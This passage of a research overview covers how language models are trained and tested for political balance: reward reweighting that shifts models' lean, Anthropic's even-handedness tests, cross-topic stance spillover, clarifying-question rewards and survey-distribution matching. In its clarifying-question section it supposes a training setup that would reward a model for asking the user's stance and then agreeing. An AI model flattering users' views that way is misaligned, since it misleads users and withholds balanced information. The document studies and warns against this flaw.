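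Each model wrote several candidate answers per question, which argued the two sides to different degrees. Gaebler and colleagues then changed the two political weights:

r′ = r + (λ/2) × σ × (g_right − g_left)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the original reward, and λ sets how strongly the new reward favours conservative arguments over liberal ones. They trained the model on the candidate answer with the highest reward for each of 1,000 questions. They repeated this with values of λ from −3 to 3, and with two extreme settings that put the political scores ahead of everything else. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the new answers from −3 (liberals would like them more) to +3 (conservatives would like them more).

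As λ rose, all three models moved to the right. The distance between the extremes was about as large as the spread among existing commercial and open models, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that spread. The shift also appeared on 200 questions from seven subjects left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Harmfulness stayed fairly stable when the political weights changed, but some of the trained models followed instructions less well than the originals.

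An example with invented scores shows how the weights determine the choice between answers to the question about abortion. The first number in each pair of weights applies to left-leaning arguments. The other 87 items are assumed to be equal.

| Answer | Left score | Right score | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | With 0.5 and 1.5 | With −0.5 and 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues both sides fully | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
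| Argues only the left's side | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Argues only the right's side | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Argues neither side | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward even when conservative arguments count three times as much as liberal ones. It no longer does once the weight on liberal arguments is negative, because leaving them out then raises the reward. If both weights were negative, the answer that argues neither side would get the highest reward. For a developer who wants balanced answers, having positive weights on both sides and candidate answers that argue both sides well therefore matters more than having exactly equal weights.

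The lean score is a weaker guide to balance, because one-sided answers can average out to zero, as can answers that both sides dislike. Stray and colleagues' approval ratings would help distinguish these cases. The averages also combine all three wordings, so they don't give a separate result for the neutral questions, which are the closest to a bare term.

### Anthropic's character training

Anthropic trains Claude on a shorter list of written traits. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes this "character training", in which reinforcement learning rewards answers that come closer to the traits. Anthropic has used political traits since early 2024. One is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to give information on subjects such as abortion rights and gun control without taking a side.

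To test the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposite political sides, for example one about Democratic and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the model helped equally with both, giving similar depth and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

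Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%.

A Claude model graded other Claude models, which is a concern, but GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies in which one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

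It is harder to tell how much the training contributed, because Anthropic didn't publish scores for a version of Claude without character training. It also ran Claude with its usual system prompt, which included an instruction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. One of the trained traits is to avoid producing rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, which conflicts with the test prompts that request a persuasive essay. The low refusal rates suggest that Claude usually wrote the essay.

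### A bare term has no pair

A paired test doesn't measure what a model does when the prompt is only the word "abortion". Two models could both score 100% by writing equally good essays for and against legal abortion when asked, even if one responds to the word alone by setting out both positions and the other always argues for legal abortion.

Later results from other tests suggest that a high score on paired prompts doesn't guarantee balanced answers by default. Grok 4 did very well on Anthropic's pairs, but Grok 4.3 was among the most one-sided models in both the Swedish study and The Washington Post's test. Newer Claude models were more balanced than Grok in both, but still far from consistently balanced. The comparison is rough because Anthropic tested earlier versions and because a proposal is a more leading prompt than a bare term.

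Anthropic's test also measures how often an answer acknowledges opposing views, which is more relevant to a prompt that is only a contested term. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Those figures aren't necessarily bad, because many of the requests were for one side's case. A model that has learned to leave out the other side when asked for an essay arguing for one side may still include it when the user hasn't asked for either side.

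The traits could carry over to bare terms better than the test can measure. Anthropic could reward the first trait on bare terms, since a reader can try to guess the politics behind any answer, including a reply to one word. It could also add the bare term to each pair as a third prompt and have graders judge which of the other two answers the reply resembles more. A fair default would resemble both about equally.

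### Training on one topic moves the others

Gaebler and colleagues wanted the political shift to spread to new topics, but that spread is a problem for a developer who wants to correct a lean on immigration alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines why it happens. In one example, training a model on right-leaning answers about race also moved its answers about the economy to the right.

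The researchers used a set of about 6,000 instructions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For each topic, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the same model, then measured how differently each neuron responded in the two copies. About 4.35% of all neurons differed strongly on all six topics, and the researchers called these general political neurons. Another 0.65% were topic-specific.

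To test whether these neurons affect stance, the researchers copied their activity from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was writing. Copying the general neurons' activity moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly moved answers on their own topic. The researchers propose that training on one topic changes both kinds of neuron, and that the changes to the general ones affect answers on other topics.

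Their remedy, InhibitFT, freezes the general neurons during training. It reduced the spillover by 20% on average without weakening the intended change. About four fifths of the spillover remained, so either the general neurons aren't the whole mechanism or training can produce the spillover through other neurons when these are frozen. The definition of "general" may be part of the reason, because it excludes neurons that matter for only five of the six topics, and InhibitFT leaves those free to change.

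Until a better remedy exists, a developer who corrects one topic needs to retest the others. A model that leaned left on immigration and was neutral on crime could end up neutral on immigration but leaning right on crime. A test limited to immigration would show only the improvement.

### Scoring a question by what happens next

Training can also teach a model to ask, but the usual method discourages it. Raters normally compare single replies, and a complete answer looks better than a question, even when the answer assumes something the user didn't mean. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) instead scores each question by how the conversation turns out.

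One training method takes an ambiguous question with several known answers and creates a simulated user for each answer. When the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies according to what they meant, and the model then answers each of them. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins ties, so that the model doesn't ask unnecessarily.

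The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on 1,960 factual questions. The last column scores how well the model's answers match those the users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Model's turns per conversation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, copying example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
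| Always asks, trained on later turns | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on later turns | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Looking ahead produced better clarifying questions, while the ordinary reward model brought no improvement. Deciding when to ask was harder. A version based on Llama 2 matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. But the labels are an imperfect standard, because clarifying questions sometimes helped the model with clear requests too.

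Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained the two skills with separate rewards. A question earns more if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model calculates both probabilities, so the standard doesn't shift during training. A second reward adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 when the model fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

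On questions about financial reports, the researchers' trained 7-billion-parameter model asked a clarifying question on 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Prompting alone did worse, as the untrained model, when allowed to choose, asked on 33% of the ambiguous requests and 41% of the clear ones. Even the trained model would ask many needless questions, because only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones.

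*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes one system whose needless questions lowered its reward from 0.584 to 0.486. The system was no more accurate than a model that never asked (78.2% against 79.2%).

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask about missing details before an image model draws. In a study with 76 people who were trying to reproduce a photograph, pictures made with the trained model's help came closer to the target, and people answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9. In simulations where the model could decide when to stop asking, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the missing details. The people in the study could also consult the photograph, while someone who types "a dairy farm" without knowing how cows are kept may have no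 answer when the model asks about pasture or a barn.

### "Abortion" with a price on each turn

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price of asking into the reward. Their model can guess, give several answers or ask, and its reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

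with accuracy from 0 to 100. A question pays if it raises the expected accuracy by more than α. The model sees α and β in its prompt and learns to adapt. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked in 55% of conversations when a question cost nothing, 43% when it cost 2 points and 18% when it cost 20. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only instructions and no such training, asked more often as the price rose.

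The same calculation works for the prompt "abortion". Suppose 50% of the people who type it want the law, 30% want medical information and 20% want the moral arguments (all numbers here are invented). An answer on the right subject earns 100 points. A wrong guess loses 40, because a patient who wanted medical facts may resent a page of moral philosophy. An overview of all three subjects earns 85 because it is less thorough, and it loses 0.1 points for each of its 200 extra words.

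| Policy | Calculation | If a question costs 10 | If a question costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the law | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Give an overview | 85 − 20 | 65 | 65 |
| Ask, then answer | 100 − α | 90 | 60 |

Guessing is the worst policy at either price. The choice between asking and an overview depends on how much the user minds an extra turn. Someone typing at a desk might not mind, while someone who expected an immediate answer might close the window. In general, if p is the probability of the likeliest reading, V the value of a right answer and L the loss from a wrong one, asking beats guessing when

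α < (1 − p)(V + L)

The limit here is 0.5 × 140 = 70 points. If earlier messages made the legal reading 95% likely, the limit would fall to 0.05 × 140 = 7 points, and the model should usually just answer.

This works because a question can establish which subject the user wants. It fails if the simulated users also expect a particular verdict. Suppose Zhang, Knox and Choi's method simulated one user who expects to read that abortion is wrong and another who expects to read that it isn't. The model would score best by asking "Are you pro-life or pro-choice?" and then agreeing with the answer. The training would then reward sycophancy and break OpenAI's rule against inferring a user's preferred view.

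A developer can avoid this by specifying the subject each simulated user wants, but not the verdict they hope for. When a user wants the moral arguments, the model could be rewarded if people on both sides approve of its response. None of these papers on clarifying questions tests this approach, because their tasks have correct answers or target images.

### Matching the distribution of opinions

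A developer could instead train a model to give each opinion as often as a population holds it, which Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. The training data are surveys. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every answer option, and training moves those probabilities towards the shares of people who chose each one. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) minimizes

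D = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of people who chose option a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. D is zero when the two match. If 60% of people support a policy and 40% oppose it, a model at 90% and 10% has a D of 0.31.

The choice of training objective may matter little. The same paper also trained Llama 2 7B to minimize the Wasserstein distance, the measure that Törnberg and Schimmel used to compare models with the parties. On survey questions not used in training, both versions were at similar Wasserstein distances from the public's answers.

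Adjusting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, takes less compute than training, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) explains why it can be insufficient. If 60% of people support a policy but the model gives support a probability of only 40%, raising the temperature can bring that figure close to 50% but never past it. Changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is more likely, so making support the majority answer requires training.

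The training target can also be a narrower group than the general public. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) puts a respondent's background in the prompt and trains the model on the answers of people with that background. This suits researchers simulating a survey, but a bare prompt contains no background information.

Even a perfect match doesn't give an individual user a balanced answer. With a 60/40 split, anyone who asks about the policy a single time reads only one side. Someone who asks twice gets opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and may conclude that the model is unreliable. If the company sets the model to always pick the most likely option, the training on the minority's share has no visible effect.

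These methods also train the choice between short options such as A and B, but a chatbot's reply to "immigration" is several paragraphs long. A model that picks options in the right proportions won't necessarily write essays in those proportions.

Stating the distribution in the text, for example as the shares of adults who support and oppose the policy, would be more useful to a user who sees only one answer, because it would show the minority's share. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could already describe a 70/30 split correctly, although it couldn't sample from one. The user would still need the arguments, because the size of a group doesn't explain why its members hold their view.
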